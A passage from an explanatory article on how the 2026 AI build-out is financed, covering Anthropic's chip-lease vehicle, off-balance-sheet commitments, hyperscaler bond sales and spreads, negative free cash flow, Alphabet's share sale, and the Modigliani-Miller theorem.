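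Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, described the deal in the school's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*. A special purpose vehicle owned by Apollo's financing arm borrows money, buys Broadcom chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose lease payments service the debt. Anthropic does not have the $35 billion of borrowing on its books, though under the usual rules it would record a lease liability as the chips come into use.

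The vehicle's debt has three classes, according to Quartz (2026):

| Notes | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above Treasuries | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stopped paying while the vehicle still owed all of this, the vehicle would sell the chips, and the A noteholders would have first claim on the money. If the chips sold for $32 billion, the A noteholders would recover their $30 billion and the B noteholders would get $2 billion of their $4.5 billion. If the chips sold for $15 billion, the A noteholders would still recover everything, because Broadcom would pay the missing $15 billion, but the B noteholders would get nothing. The B noteholders receive an extra 2.75 percentage points of interest for taking this risk.

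So Broadcom's shareholders would bear part of the cost if Anthropic failed, although Broadcom is neither the borrower nor the tenant. Hepp points out that the guarantee is weakest in the conditions that would trigger it. If several AI developers stopped paying at once, their lenders would all be selling used chips into the same market. Broadcom would have to cover larger losses just as demand for its new chips fell. Hepp compares Broadcom to the bond insurers before the 2008 financial crisis, which had guaranteed securities that failed together.

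Meta's guarantee is supported by a large advertising business that could pay for a campus Meta no longer wanted, but the lenders have no other company to rely on if Meta fails. Anthropic's senior lenders can rely on two companies, though both depend on demand for AI.

Other suppliers support their customers in similar ways. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy any unsold data-center capacity through early 2032 from CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power. According to the Federal Reserve's November report, chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of chips used as loan collateral, so a downturn could cost them far more than the liabilities they have recorded.

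### How much companies owe and have promised

Hepp's map shows how much of the money already lent for AI sits outside the hyperscalers' bonds. The figures are rounded, and describe debt outstanding instead of a year's issuance:

- Investors hold about $520 billion of the hyperscalers' unsecured bonds.
- Loans for individual projects and data centers add about $250 billion, usually with much shorter terms.
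- Infrastructure securities and other asset-backed securities come to roughly $60 billion.
- Specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets.
- Private credit accounts for approximately $200 billion, which Hepp calls an estimate of his own and not an observed total.

These add up to about $1.07 trillion, and the hyperscalers' bonds are slightly less than half of that. The private credit figure is the least certain. The bonds' share would be 54% if the true amount of private credit were $100 billion, and 41% if it were $400 billion. Hepp left out support from suppliers, such as Nvidia's deal with CoreWeave, because nobody can measure it reliably. He built the map for a stress test of the whole system, and found that the investors who would take the first losses are mostly outside the regulated banks.

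Bank of America's bond count excludes leases that have not begun. S&P Global Ratings found about $675 billion of these at the hyperscalers, according to Chicago Booth, which gives no date for the figure. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) reports that Moody's found $662 billion at the end of 2025, so S&P's figure probably describes about the same time. Moody's total was $969 billion including leases already running.

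The commitments kept growing in 2026. In *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever*, Ma (2026) reported in July that Moody's had raised its estimate of off-balance-sheet obligations to $1.2 trillion, and that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which also included long-term purchase contracts, had estimated $1.65 trillion, eight times the level of four years earlier.

In November, two central banks published figures larger than the bond count. The Federal Reserve examined seven companies and found more than $1 trillion in leases that had not started, plus more than $2 trillion in take-or-pay contracts and guarantees of resale value, as Lichtenberg reported. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It put the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion,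 according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reported that the total, "slightly more than $4 trillion", includes debt already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities.

| Estimate by | Date | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, in Shaping Tomorrow | End of 2025 | Five hyperscalers' future data-center rent | $969 billion, including $662 billion for leases not begun |
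| S&P, in Chicago Booth | Not given | Hyperscalers' signed leases not begun | About $675 billion |
| Moody's, in Ma | Reported July 2026 | Hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet obligations | $1.2 trillion, including over $820 billion for sites under construction |
| Nikkei, in Ma | Reported July 2026 | Five technology companies' leases and purchase contracts off the balance sheet | $1.65 trillion |
| Federal Reserve, in Lichtenberg | Mid-2026 | Seven companies' leases not begun, take-or-pay contracts and guarantees | Over $3 trillion |
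| Bank of England, in Morningstar | November 2026 | Hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments | Over $4 trillion |

The two central banks' estimates are closer than they look, because only the Bank of England's includes debt already issued. Adding the roughly $800 billion of debt on the seven companies' balance sheets raises the Federal Reserve's estimate from $3 trillion to at least $3.8 trillion. The Federal Reserve also added Broadcom and Nvidia to the usual five companies, while the Bank of England added SpaceX, according to Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*.

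Neither total includes the commitments of smaller companies. CoreWeave alone has signed leases for $38.5 billion of future rent on sites that have not yet opened, according to a company filing on edgar.tools. That figure excludes another site where the rent could reach $14.4 billion.

### Why commitments are not the same as debt

Much of the $4 trillion is rent and purchases that the hyperscalers have committed to pay for in future years, added up without discounting, rather than money they have borrowed. If a company will pay $1 billion of rent a year for fifteen years, the commitment counts as $15 billion, though at a discount rate of 5% it is worth about $10.4 billion today. Bond tallies count only the principal and leave out interest. A fifteen-year bond of $10 billion with a 5% coupon counts as $10 billion, even though the company will pay $17.5 billion in all. The Federal Reserve cautions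 that its figures for commitments are "not directly comparable" with debt.

The guarantees inflate the total further. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, described the $3 trillion as a "potential maximum", and a company would pay the full amount of a resale guarantee only if the asset became worthless. Useful buildings with a power connection are unlikely to lose all their value, though old chips might come closer to it.

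Companies can also get out of some commitments, though they usually have to pay to do so. In January 2026, Alphabet signed a power contract that it expects to cost $9.9 billion between 2027 and 2047. If the project fails to meet certain conditions, Alphabet will instead make a single payment of about $3.5 billion and take over the generating equipment. Meta's four-year leases also allow it to leave, but doing so could trigger the guarantee.

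Customers may pay for a company's commitments, which is the best reason not to treat them as a pure burden. If a cloud company owes $10 billion of rent over ten years and its customers have contracted to pay $14 billion for the computing power, the lease looks more like an ordinary cost of sales. But the protection depends on the customers' contracts. Chicago Booth notes that a ten-year contract offers little security if the customer can cancel after 90 days. The customers' money may also come partly from the suppliers. Hyperscalers and chip designers often buy shares in the smaller companies whose borrowing they support, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that such circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge.

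Adding commitments to bonds can also count the same asset twice. In El Paso, adding a $13 billion guarantee to $12.5 billion of debt gives $25.5 billion, before any rent. But the rent and the guarantee exist to repay the debt, so the lenders can collect only once on what the venture owes them. Double counting also occurs when one company rents a building and sells the computing power inside it to another. The total then includes both the first company's lease and the second company's purchase contract, although the second company's payments fund the lease.

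These are reasons not to add the $309 billion to the $4 trillion, which also already includes most of the hyperscalers' bonds. Even after discounting and removing duplicates, the total would still be large. Moody's treats its $1.2 trillion as equivalent to debt because the companies will owe substantial rent when the sites open. It also judged that the hyperscalers' balance sheets remain among the strongest of any companies and that their investment-grade ratings face no imminent risk.

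But shares can fall without any danger of default. Companies disclose many of these obligations only in notes to their accounts, and outsiders often cannot tell which company will bear a loss. Barr warned that this opacity can make a selloff worse, "as it is hard to know where risk resides". Investors who do not know which companies have guaranteed a failing project may sell shares in every company likely to have done so.

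## How the bond market takes in the debt and what it charges

Public bonds have a market price, unlike leases and guarantees, whose cost to a company outsiders can only estimate. Each bond sale sets the spread that lenders demand that day, and later trading shows whether they still think it was enough.

### Amazon's sale on 7 July

Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds on 7 July 2026. The sale went less smoothly than the big technology bond sales before it.

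A company first hires banks to run the sale. Amazon used Barclays, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley. Banks often begin by asking a few large investors, in confidence, how much they would buy and at what spread. They ask only a few because news of a coming sale pushes down the price of the company's existing bonds. Amazon's banks may have done this, but most investors had no warning. Bank of America, which was not one of the four banks, called the sale a "surprise", according to Gerut (2026), in *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield*.

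The banks then announce the sale with an opening spread for each maturity, which they set high to attract orders. On Amazon's longest bond, due in 2066, the banks cut the spread by 0.2 percentage points to about 1.25 points above Treasuries, according to TTNews' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026). The opening spread must therefore have been around 1.45 points.

Investors reply with the amounts they want, and orders for all the maturities together peaked at $62 billion. Then the banks trimmed the spread by a fraction of a percentage point, and investors withdrew about a third of their orders. That left about $41 billion, or 1.6 times the bonds on sale, as SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026) reported. Even that may overstate what investors wanted, because they tend to order extra when they expect to receive only part of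 their order. On average, Amazon's buyers got about 61 cents of bonds for each dollar they ordered.

Last, the banks add the final spread to the Treasury yield, set the coupon and divide up the bonds. The 2066 bond pays 6.25%, which implies a Treasury yield of about 5%.

Although the banks cut the opening spread, Amazon still paid more than its existing bonds yielded. Bank of America put this extra yield, called the new-issue concession, at 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points on the longest bonds. That implies comparable older Amazon bonds were trading at a spread of about 1.05 points. With more orders, the banks could have cut the spread on the new bonds closer to that level.

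The concession cost Amazon very little. Of the $25 billion, $9 billion falls due in 2046 or later. An extra 0.2 percentage points of interest on that $9 billion comes to $18 million a year, compared with the almost $200 billion Amazon expected to spend in 2026.

Owners of older bonds lost more, because an old Amazon bond falls in price until it yields about as much as a nearly identical new one. The prices of similar companies' bonds adjust too, because those companies borrow from the same investors. Hyperscalers' spreads widened by 0.06 to 0.15 percentage points that day, according to Bank of America. Hyperscalers had about $520 billion of bonds, according to Hepp's map. If the prices of those bonds are as sensitive to yields as the prices of Amazon's new ones, a widening of 0.1 percentage points would cost their owners roughly $4 billion.

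Buyers care a lot about the next sale. People familiar with Amazon's July deal told reporters that it completed the company's dollar borrowing for the year, apart from any opportunistic sales. Bank of America judged the deal the weakest hyperscaler sale since Meta's in October 2025 and wrote that "investors are pushing back", though it did not consider this serious yet. The bank counted $270 billion in AI-related bond sales for the year to that point, including $76 billion from companies other than the hyperscalers.

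### Who buys, and how much they can hold

Public pension funds and insurance companies are among the biggest buyers of investment-grade bonds, according to iTiger's *The almighty bond market says the AI bubble won't pop anytime soon*. They have promised to pay pensions and claims for decades and want dependable income to match. Foreign investors and savers, who buy through funds, are also important. In 2025, nearly half a trillion dollars flowed into taxable bond funds, and foreign investors bought about $304 billion of American corporate bonds, Fortune (2026) reported.

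Some funds copy a bond index, which weights each company by the value of its bonds. When a company borrows more, these funds have to buy more of its debt. In August, Amazon, the fifth-largest borrower in the $7.5 trillion Bloomberg U.S. Corporate Index, made up 1.4% of the index and Oracle 1.3%, according to Chief Investment Officer's *AI Debt Issuance Taking Up More Room in Bond Indexes*. The growth rates in the article imply that technology companies' share rose from about 9.3% at the end of 2024 to 10.7%.

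This automatic demand is limited. The two main exchange-traded funds that follow the Bloomberg index together hold less than $4 billion, so a 1.4% weight in both comes to about $53 million of Amazon bonds. Other funds track other indexes, and some are much larger, but most of a $25 billion sale has to go to managers who can choose whether to buy.

Those managers still watch the index, because clients judge them against it. A manager who keeps 1% of a fund in Amazon bonds when the index has 1.4% is "underweight", and will beat the index if Amazon's bonds do worse than the rest. Kevin SigRist, who runs investments for North Carolina's $143 billion pension system, told Fortune in March that the system was generally underweight in the hyperscalers. He liked their yields of nearly 5% and their strong balance sheets, but thought the spreads were "very, very tight".

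Many institutions also cap how much they will lend to any one company. Suppose an insurer has $50 billion of bonds and a limit of 2% per borrower, or $1 billion. It owns $700 million of Meta's bonds and $250 million of the bonds that financed Meta's Louisiana campus. If it counts both as lending to Meta, it can buy only another $50 million, however high the yield.

Loren Moran, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, said in a Reuters report that some institutions are approaching their limits for this reason (*Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, carried by KSL). Debt that Meta keeps out of its own accounts can therefore still reduce how much of Meta's ordinary debt investors can buy.

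### Why long bonds are harder to place

A forty-year bond costs no more to buy than a three-year bond of the same size, but its price moves much more when yields change. Fund managers usually limit how much a whole portfolio's value can move, so a long bond uses up more of that limit than a short one.

Amazon's July sale included both kinds of bonds. Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that represented the company, published their sizes and coupons. The last column below shows the calculated loss in each group's value if the bonds started at face value and their yield rose by 0.1 percentage points.

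| Due | Amount sold | Coupon | Loss if yields rise by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $3.5 billion | 4.6% | $10 million |
| 2031 | $4.25 billion | 4.8% | $19 million |
| 2033 | $3 billion | 5.1% | $17 million |
| 2036 | $4.5 billion | 5.3% | $35 million |
| 2046 | $2.75 billion | 6.0% | $32 million |
| 2056 | $4 billion | 6.1% | $55 million |
| 2066 | $2.25 billion | 6.25% | $33 million |

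Amazon also sold $750 million of floating-rate bonds, whose prices barely change when yields rise because their interest adjusts with the market. The losses on the rest come to about $200 million. The bonds due in 2046 or later raised 36% of the money but carry about 60% of the interest-rate risk. If Amazon had borrowed the whole $25 billion for five years at 4.8%, the same rise in yields would have cost its lenders about $110 million.

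Insurers and pension funds can bear rising yields better than most investors because the present value of the pensions and claims they will have to pay falls along with the value of their long bonds. They therefore buy many of the longest bonds, and a few technology companies are now competing for their money. In *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026), credit strategists said that AI borrowing strains investors' portfolios because it will last for years and companies give little notice of it.

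The strain does not yet show in the market as a whole. Nick Gendron, who manages Bloomberg's bond indexes, told Chief Investment Officer that the AI bonds had barely changed the corporate index's average maturity or its sensitivity to interest rates.

### What a year did to the price of borrowing

The yield on hyperscaler bonds due in 2035 rose from 4.75% to 5.7% in the year to August 2026, according to Dow Jones. Of that 0.95-point increase, 0.61 points came from a wider spread over Treasuries, which reached 1.05 points, and the other 0.34 came from higher Treasury yields.

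For example, an investor who paid $1,000 for such a bond a year earlier, with a coupon of 4.75%, would have seen its value fall to about $935 by August, when it had nine years left to run. The wider spread alone would have taken $43 off the price, and higher Treasury yields account for the other $22 or so. The investor would also have received $47.50 in interest, so the overall loss would have been about $18, or 1.8%.

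One much weaker company can raise a five-company average well above the spreads of the other four. Oracle's bond due in 2031 had a spread of about 1.8 points in July. If Oracle's spread in the 2035 average was similar, and that average weights the five companies equally, the other four averaged about 0.86 points.

### A divided market and a record year

By September, Reuters was describing a split between AI borrowers and the rest of the bond market. Bonds from AI-related companies had a spread of about 1.15 percentage points, according to Goldman Sachs data, compared with 0.78 for investment-grade bonds in general. The comparison is approximate because the figures come from different data providers. The gap between AI borrowers and everyone else was probably a little wider than 0.37 points, since the general figure includes AI bonds.

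Recent sales showed the same split. Alphabet had to offer a large concession in August, according to the bank BNY. In September, the insurance broker Aon sold $13.5 billion of bonds to pay for an acquisition and received $65 billion of orders, which let its banks cut the spread on the thirty-year bonds by 0.35 percentage points. Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, calculated that orders for each dollar of hyperscaler bonds fell from nearly $5 in February to less than $2 in July (Ma, 2026, *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt*). For investment-grade bonds in general, the figure fell by only about 50 cents.

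Investors still bought the bonds. American investment-grade sales for the year were due to reach $1.76 trillion on 26 October, passing the 2020 record of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to Bloomberg's count in *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026). 정 reported that companies sold $1.59 trillion in all of 2025. Adjusted for inflation, however, sales were higher in 2020, when interest rates were close to zero, because consumer prices have risen by about a quarter since then.

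Three days later, Microsoft started selling about $25 billion of bonds, its first US investment-grade sale in more than nine years, according to *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026). Investors ordered more than four times as much as the company was offering (Söderlund, 2026, *Storslam för Microsoft*, in Swedish), so plenty of money was still available to a suitable borrower at a suitable price.

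The extra yield that companies had to offer to sell new AI bonds, called a concession, was rising. Goldman Sachs found that it averaged about 0.18 percentage points in the first days of November, compared with about 0.08 for AI deals since the start of 2025, according to iFeng's Chinese report *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026). Other companies were paying less than 0.07. Hyperscalers had just sold $67 billion of bonds in a week, partly to raise money early for 2027. The November average covers only a few days of sales, and that much borrowing in one week would have raised concessions even without a lasting change in demand.

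Lenders had probably begun to charge other companies more as well. On 4 November, the spread on all dollar investment-grade bonds was within 0.04 points of its March high of 0.93, or about 0.89, up from 0.78 in the September report. AI companies made up about a seventh of the market by JPMorgan's 2025 estimate. To cause the whole increase, their spreads would have had to widen by nearly 0.8 points in six weeks, which is hard to believe, though differences between the indexes could explain some of the increase. Goldman Sachs expected the spread to slightly exceed the March high before early December.

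### Too many bonds, or doubts about repayment

Lenders could be charging AI companies more because they already own as many of these bonds as they want, or because they have begun to doubt that the data centers will earn enough to cover the debt. The difference matters to shareholders because a glut should ease when the companies borrow less, while doubts about repayment are also doubts about the future income that supports the share price.

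The split in the market rules out a general shortage of money, since Aon had no trouble finding buyers. But it does not show whether the cause is a glut of AI bonds or doubts about AI companies, because either would raise spreads for those companies alone.

Microsoft's sale is better evidence that default was not lenders' main worry. Microsoft and the healthcare company Johnson & Johnson are the only American public companies with AAA ratings from both Moody's and S&P. Yet Microsoft's banks first offered its forty-year bonds at up to 1.35 percentage points above Treasuries, level with similar bonds from the lower-rated Alphabet and Amazon, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026). If lenders were worried mainly about default, the safest borrower should have started with clearly better terms. Strong demand probably let the banks cut the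 spread afterwards, so Microsoft may have ended up with an advantage.

The sale also complicates the idea of a glut, because Microsoft hadn't made an American investment-grade sale in nine years and few investors can have been close to their limit on its bonds. Investors seem to have treated Microsoft as one of a group of companies that will all keep borrowing. Russell Brownback, a fixed-income manager at BlackRock, told Reuters that wider AI spreads were simply a matter of supply and demand. JPMorgan's strategists likewise thought that investors were trying to price in "an accelerating pace of issuance", according to Ma.

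The size of the spreads also suggests that default risk alone doesn't explain them for the strongest companies. If the 1.05-point spread on the 2035 bonds covered only that risk, and lenders expected to recover 40 cents on the dollar, they would be expecting about 1.75% of such companies to default each year, or nearly 15% over nine years. A year earlier, the same calculation would have given about 6%. Few investors can believe that Alphabet's default risk is so high, or that it has more than doubled. The calculation has a weakness, however, because spreads on safe bonds have always been larger than the losses from default.

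Lenders can also lose money without a default. If Amazon's rating dropped from AA to BBB, its bonds would fall in price even if it kept making its payments. Axios reported that Moody's analysts said in July that most of the big borrowers' finances were still very strong, but saw "a material shift in the structure of their balance sheets". Some of the extra spread may compensate lenders for this milder risk.

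Slok thinks investors are reassessing the companies themselves. In September, he pointed out that the cost of insuring hyperscalers' debt against default had risen while the cost for banks, the biggest issuers of bonds, had stayed steady, according to Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*. Issuing more bonds does not automatically make the insurance more expensive, so the rise is some evidence that investors doubt the companies. But investors who hold a lot of Amazon debt may buy insurance instead of selling, so a glut of bonds could also raise the price of insurance.

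The case for doubt is stronger for the weaker borrowers. SpaceX sold its first bonds in June, so nobody could already have owned too many of them. By mid-July they had fallen to levels comparable to junk bonds. Oracle's spread is also much wider than other hyperscalers', as one would expect from its rating.

For Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, a glut probably explains most of the increase, while doubts about repayment matter more for Oracle and SpaceX. The two are hard to separate completely, because each new bond adds to both the supply investors must absorb and the debt the company must repay. A surprise sale like Amazon's also suggests that the company needs more cash than its lenders had thought. Colby Stilson, head of fixed income at Brown Advisory, cited both the supply still to come and the difficulty of seeing what the investments will earn as reasons to be selective.

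A pause in bond sales would help distinguish a glut from investors' doubts, since only the glut should ease. Companies usually sell few bonds in December, which is why Goldman Sachs expects spreads to narrow slightly by the end of the year. If AI spreads stay wide, the cause will be less clear, because investors may be preparing for 2027, when Goldman Sachs expects the hyperscalers to sell $440 billion of bonds.

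### Investors who call the bonds cheap

Some investors see the extra yield as a bargain. Ally Betancourt, a credit strategist at J.P. Morgan Private Bank, wrote that worries about credit quality may be overblown because much of the debt comes from companies with low borrowing and rising earnings. PIMCO's Mohit Mittal told Dow Jones that "a lot of things need to go wrong" for the lenders to do poorly. Both firms have a stake in the market. JPMorgan helped run Amazon's sale, and PIMCO was a main buyer of the bonds for Meta's Louisiana campus.

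Vanjani reports in *AI Bonds Could Devour The Credit Markets* that Ed Al-Hussainy of the asset manager Columbia Threadneedle called the extra spread "so fantastic" for managers who have to buy investment-grade bonds, but that he preferred mortgage-backed securities.

How attractive the bonds are depends largely on how long the buyer can hold them. An insurer that bought the 2035 bonds at 5.7% and holds them to maturity will earn about 1.05 points a year more than on Treasuries, as long as the companies pay. A fund manager whose clients look at results every year has much less room for error, because if the spread widened by another 0.17 points within a year, the fall in price would cancel that year's advantage over Treasuries. The spread widened by more than three times that much in the year to August.

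Investors in the wider market have had little reward for the risk so far, as dollar investment-grade bonds returned only 0.1 percentage points more than Treasuries in roughly the first ten months of 2026, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported by iFeng. Goldman now prefers bonds rated BBB to those rated A or AA, the grades of most hyperscalers.

Some buyers who like the bonds are holding back. Lon Erickson of Thornburg Investment Management told Reuters that many want to keep cash ready in case spreads widen further. John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, thinks they could. He argued that a company hoping to earn 30% to 50% on its AI investments may not care about paying another half or full percentage point to borrow. Higher borrowing costs normally lead companies to borrow less, which limits how far spreads can rise. But Tim Kurpis, who runs investment-grade credit at AllianceBernstein,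 told Bloomberg in October that higher costs were not restraining the technology companies.

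## What the borrowing does to shareholders' profits

The hyperscalers keep borrowing at these higher yields because most of them no longer bring in enough cash to pay for what they are building. Between July and September 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together brought in about $118 billion in cash from operations and spent about $164 billion on capital projects.

| Company | Cash from operations | Capex | Free cash flow |
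|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $42.4 billion | $77.3 billion | About −$35 billion |
| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Amazon's figures come from Moltzen, Alphabet's from Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026), and Meta's from *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn’t make sense* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Oracle spent $23.7 billion more cash than it brought in over its 2026 fiscal year. At least four of the five hyperscalers therefore spend more cash than they bring in, and Microsoft may be the exception.

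The five companies' capital spending was about $380 billion in 2025 and was on course to roughly double in 2026, according to Chicago Booth. Ma quotes Moody's describing the change as a move from "asset-light" businesses built on software to "asset-heavy" ones.

The shortfalls have grown quickly. Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of minus $7.6 billion for the twelve months to June and minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September. The shortfall grew even though operating cash flow for the twelve months to September rose 29% from the previous twelve months, to $168.3 billion.

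Alphabet's third-quarter cash flow makes its business look weaker than it was. Operating profit rose by 30% but operating cash flow fell by 13%, mainly because $17.4 billion went into inventory, tax payments, unpaid customer bills and similar items. Alphabet has begun selling its own AI chips as complete systems, which probably explains much of the inventory, and it will get that cash back when customers pay. Without this $17.4 billion reduction, its free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8 billion. However, capex includes only equipment that a company has already paid for. According to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the SEC, the company owed $29.1 billion for property and equipment at the end of June, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

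Alphabet also raised money well before it ran short. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $84.9 billion, which still covered its capex of $80.6 billion, but it raised another $56.2 billion by borrowing and $49.6 billion by selling shares. It spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions, mostly the cybersecurity company Wiz, and $22.1 billion on stakes in private companies, and added about $35 billion to its cash and securities.

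Alphabet will probably need the reserve. It expects capex of about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). If its operating cash flow in 2027 were 20% above the pace of the first nine months of 2026, it would be about $203 billion, almost $100 billion less than capex. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, including on robots and satellites, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

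### Four ways to cover the shortfall

A company that runs short of cash can build less. Alphabet would struggle to do this quickly, because by the end of June it had committed to $811 billion of purchases and other obligations, about $201 billion of it short-term. A company that builds less also gives up customers. Sales at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rose by 39% in the third quarter, the fastest growth in nearly five years. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that as the company installed new capacity, customers were "gobbling it up". He has an interest in saying so, but the sales growth supports his claim.

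The borrowing can also stop share buybacks, in which a company buys and cancels its own shares so that each remaining share gets more of the profit. Alphabet spent $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first nine months of 2026. Because Alphabet pays employees partly in shares, its share count rises whenever it stops buying. The count fell by 107 million in the first half of 2025 and rose by 142 million in the first half of 2026. Employees received about 56 million of those new shares.

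The remaining options are to sell new shares or to borrow. Suppose a company like Alphabet in June 2026 needs another $10 billion. It has 12.2 billion shares priced at $353 each and earns about $140 billion a year, excluding gains on its investments. It can borrow at 5.7%, the average yield on hyperscaler bonds due in 2035, and deduct the interest from profits taxed at 21%. The table shows how each choice changes the first year's profit per share, before counting anything the new money earns.

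| Choice | Effect on profit per share |
|---|---|
| Build $10 billion less | None at first, but the company loses whatever the assets would have earned |
| Cancel a $10 billion buyback | 0.23% lower than with the buyback |
| Sell $10 billion of shares | 0.23% lower |
| Borrow $10 billion | 0.32% lower |

Canceling a buyback costs shareholders as much as selling new shares does, although it attracts less attention. Either way, 28 million more shares are outstanding than otherwise would be.

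In the first year, borrowing reduces shareholders' profits more than issuing shares does, even though the usual argument for debt is that it spares shareholders from dilution. Alphabet's share price was high, at about $31 for each dollar of annual profit, so $10 billion of new shares carried a claim on only about $320 million of the current year's profit. Interest on $10 billion of bonds costs more than that, at $450 million after tax.

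But the interest stays the same each year, while the profit that goes to new shareholders grows with the company. Once annual profit passes about $195 billion, 40% above the starting level, the new shares cost existing shareholders more than the bonds do. At 15% annual growth, that would take three years. Existing shareholders therefore do better with debt than with new shares if the AI spending pays off, and worse if it disappoints.

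### Alphabet's share sale

Alphabet announced an $84.75 billion share sale in June, but it had not received that much by the end of the month. Its filing lists four parts:

- It sold 58 million ordinary shares to the public for $20.5 billion.
- It sold 28 million shares to Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company that Warren Buffett built, for $10 billion.
- It sold $19 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend of 6.25% a year until it turns into ordinary shares.
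- It arranged to sell up to $40 billion of further shares gradually at the market price, and had sold none of these by 30 June.

These add up to nearly $90 billion, presumably because the banks used an option to sell more than Alphabet first announced. Alphabet received about $49.6 billion in June, and Rijo reports that it sold another $12.4 billion of stock between July and September.

Because Alphabet received less from its sale than it announced, Bank of America may have counted both Alphabet's sale and SpaceX's in full. Together they come to about $136 billion of the $147 billion that was not investment-grade debt. The remaining $11 billion or so is too little to cover all the likely high-yield bonds.

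The dilution is modest. The 86 million ordinary shares sold in June increased the total by 0.7%. If Alphabet sold the entire $40 billion and the preferred stock converted, both at June's price, the increase would reach about 2.1%. An investor who owned 1% of Alphabet would then own 0.98%. The June price was also favorable, at about twice the average of less than $175 that Alphabet had paid for the 164 million shares it bought back a year earlier, in the first half of 2025.

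The preferred stock costs Alphabet more than debt does. Its dividends come to about $1.2 billion a year, and Alphabet cannot deduct them from its taxable profit as it can interest. A bond at 5.7% costs 4.5% after tax, while the preferred stock costs the full 6.25%. In return, Alphabet never has to repay the money.

Alphabet intends to use the $40 billion mainly to pay taxes on shares it grants to employees, which it previously paid with cash from its operations. Covering those taxes by selling new shares frees the same amount of cash for data centers, so the sale can indirectly fund them despite its stated purpose. Meta may be preparing for something similar. It plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, which would let it pay for investments and acquisitions with stock without weakening its current voting structure.

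### When the source of the money makes no difference

In 1958, the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller proved that, under certain conditions, a company's value does not depend on how it raises money. Their proof relies on shareholders being able to borrow too.

In a simple example, two companies each earn $10 billion a year before interest from identical assets. One has no debt, and its shares are worth $100 billion. The other owes $40 billion at 5% interest, so $8 billion a year remains for its shareholders. An investor who owns 1% of the indebted company's shares gets $80 million a year.

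The investor could get the same income another way:

1. Borrow $400 million at 5% and add $600 million of savings.
2. Buy 1% of the debt-free company for $1 billion, which brings in $100 million a year.
3. Pay $20 million of interest and keep $80 million.

Both routes produce the same income with the same risk, so they should cost the same. One percent of the indebted company's shares must therefore be worth $600 million, and all of them $60 billion. Adding its $40 billion of debt gives $100 billion, the same value as the debt-free company. If the indebted company's shares cost more than $60 billion, investors would sell them and buy the debt-free company's shares with borrowed money instead.

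The indebted company's shareholders earn 13.3% a year on their money, while the debt-free company's shareholders earn 10%. The higher return compensates them for larger swings in their income. If both companies' operating profits fell by half, the debt-free company's shareholders would lose half their income. The indebted company would still owe $2 billion of interest, so its shareholders' income would fall from $8 billion to $3 billion, or by more than 60%.

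The proof assumes that there are no taxes, that financial distress does not itself harm a company, and that investors can borrow as cheaply as companies and know as much as their managers do. None of these assumptions is quite true. Taxes favor debt, because a company paying 5.7% interest on $100 billion of debt saves about $1.2 billion of tax a year. Financial distress makes debt less attractive, because customers may avoid long contracts with a supplier that could fail, engineers leave, and the company may have to sell good assets cheaply.

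These costs are remote for Alphabet, which had $242.5 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of June against $98.2 billion of long-term debt. Much of those holdings is probably its stake in SpaceX, which it could not sell quickly without pushing down the price. Oracle is more exposed. It has nearly $130 billion of debt, is rated one step above junk, and depends heavily on a $300 billion contract with OpenAI.

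Alphabet's shares fell by more than 11% after its October results, a loss of over $280 billion. The technology analyst Luke Lango wrote that the market was punishing the company for funding AI "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". The theorem helps in judging this explanation. A company's own cash also belongs to its shareholders, since the company could have paid it out to them, so spending it on chips uses their money just as selling new shares does.

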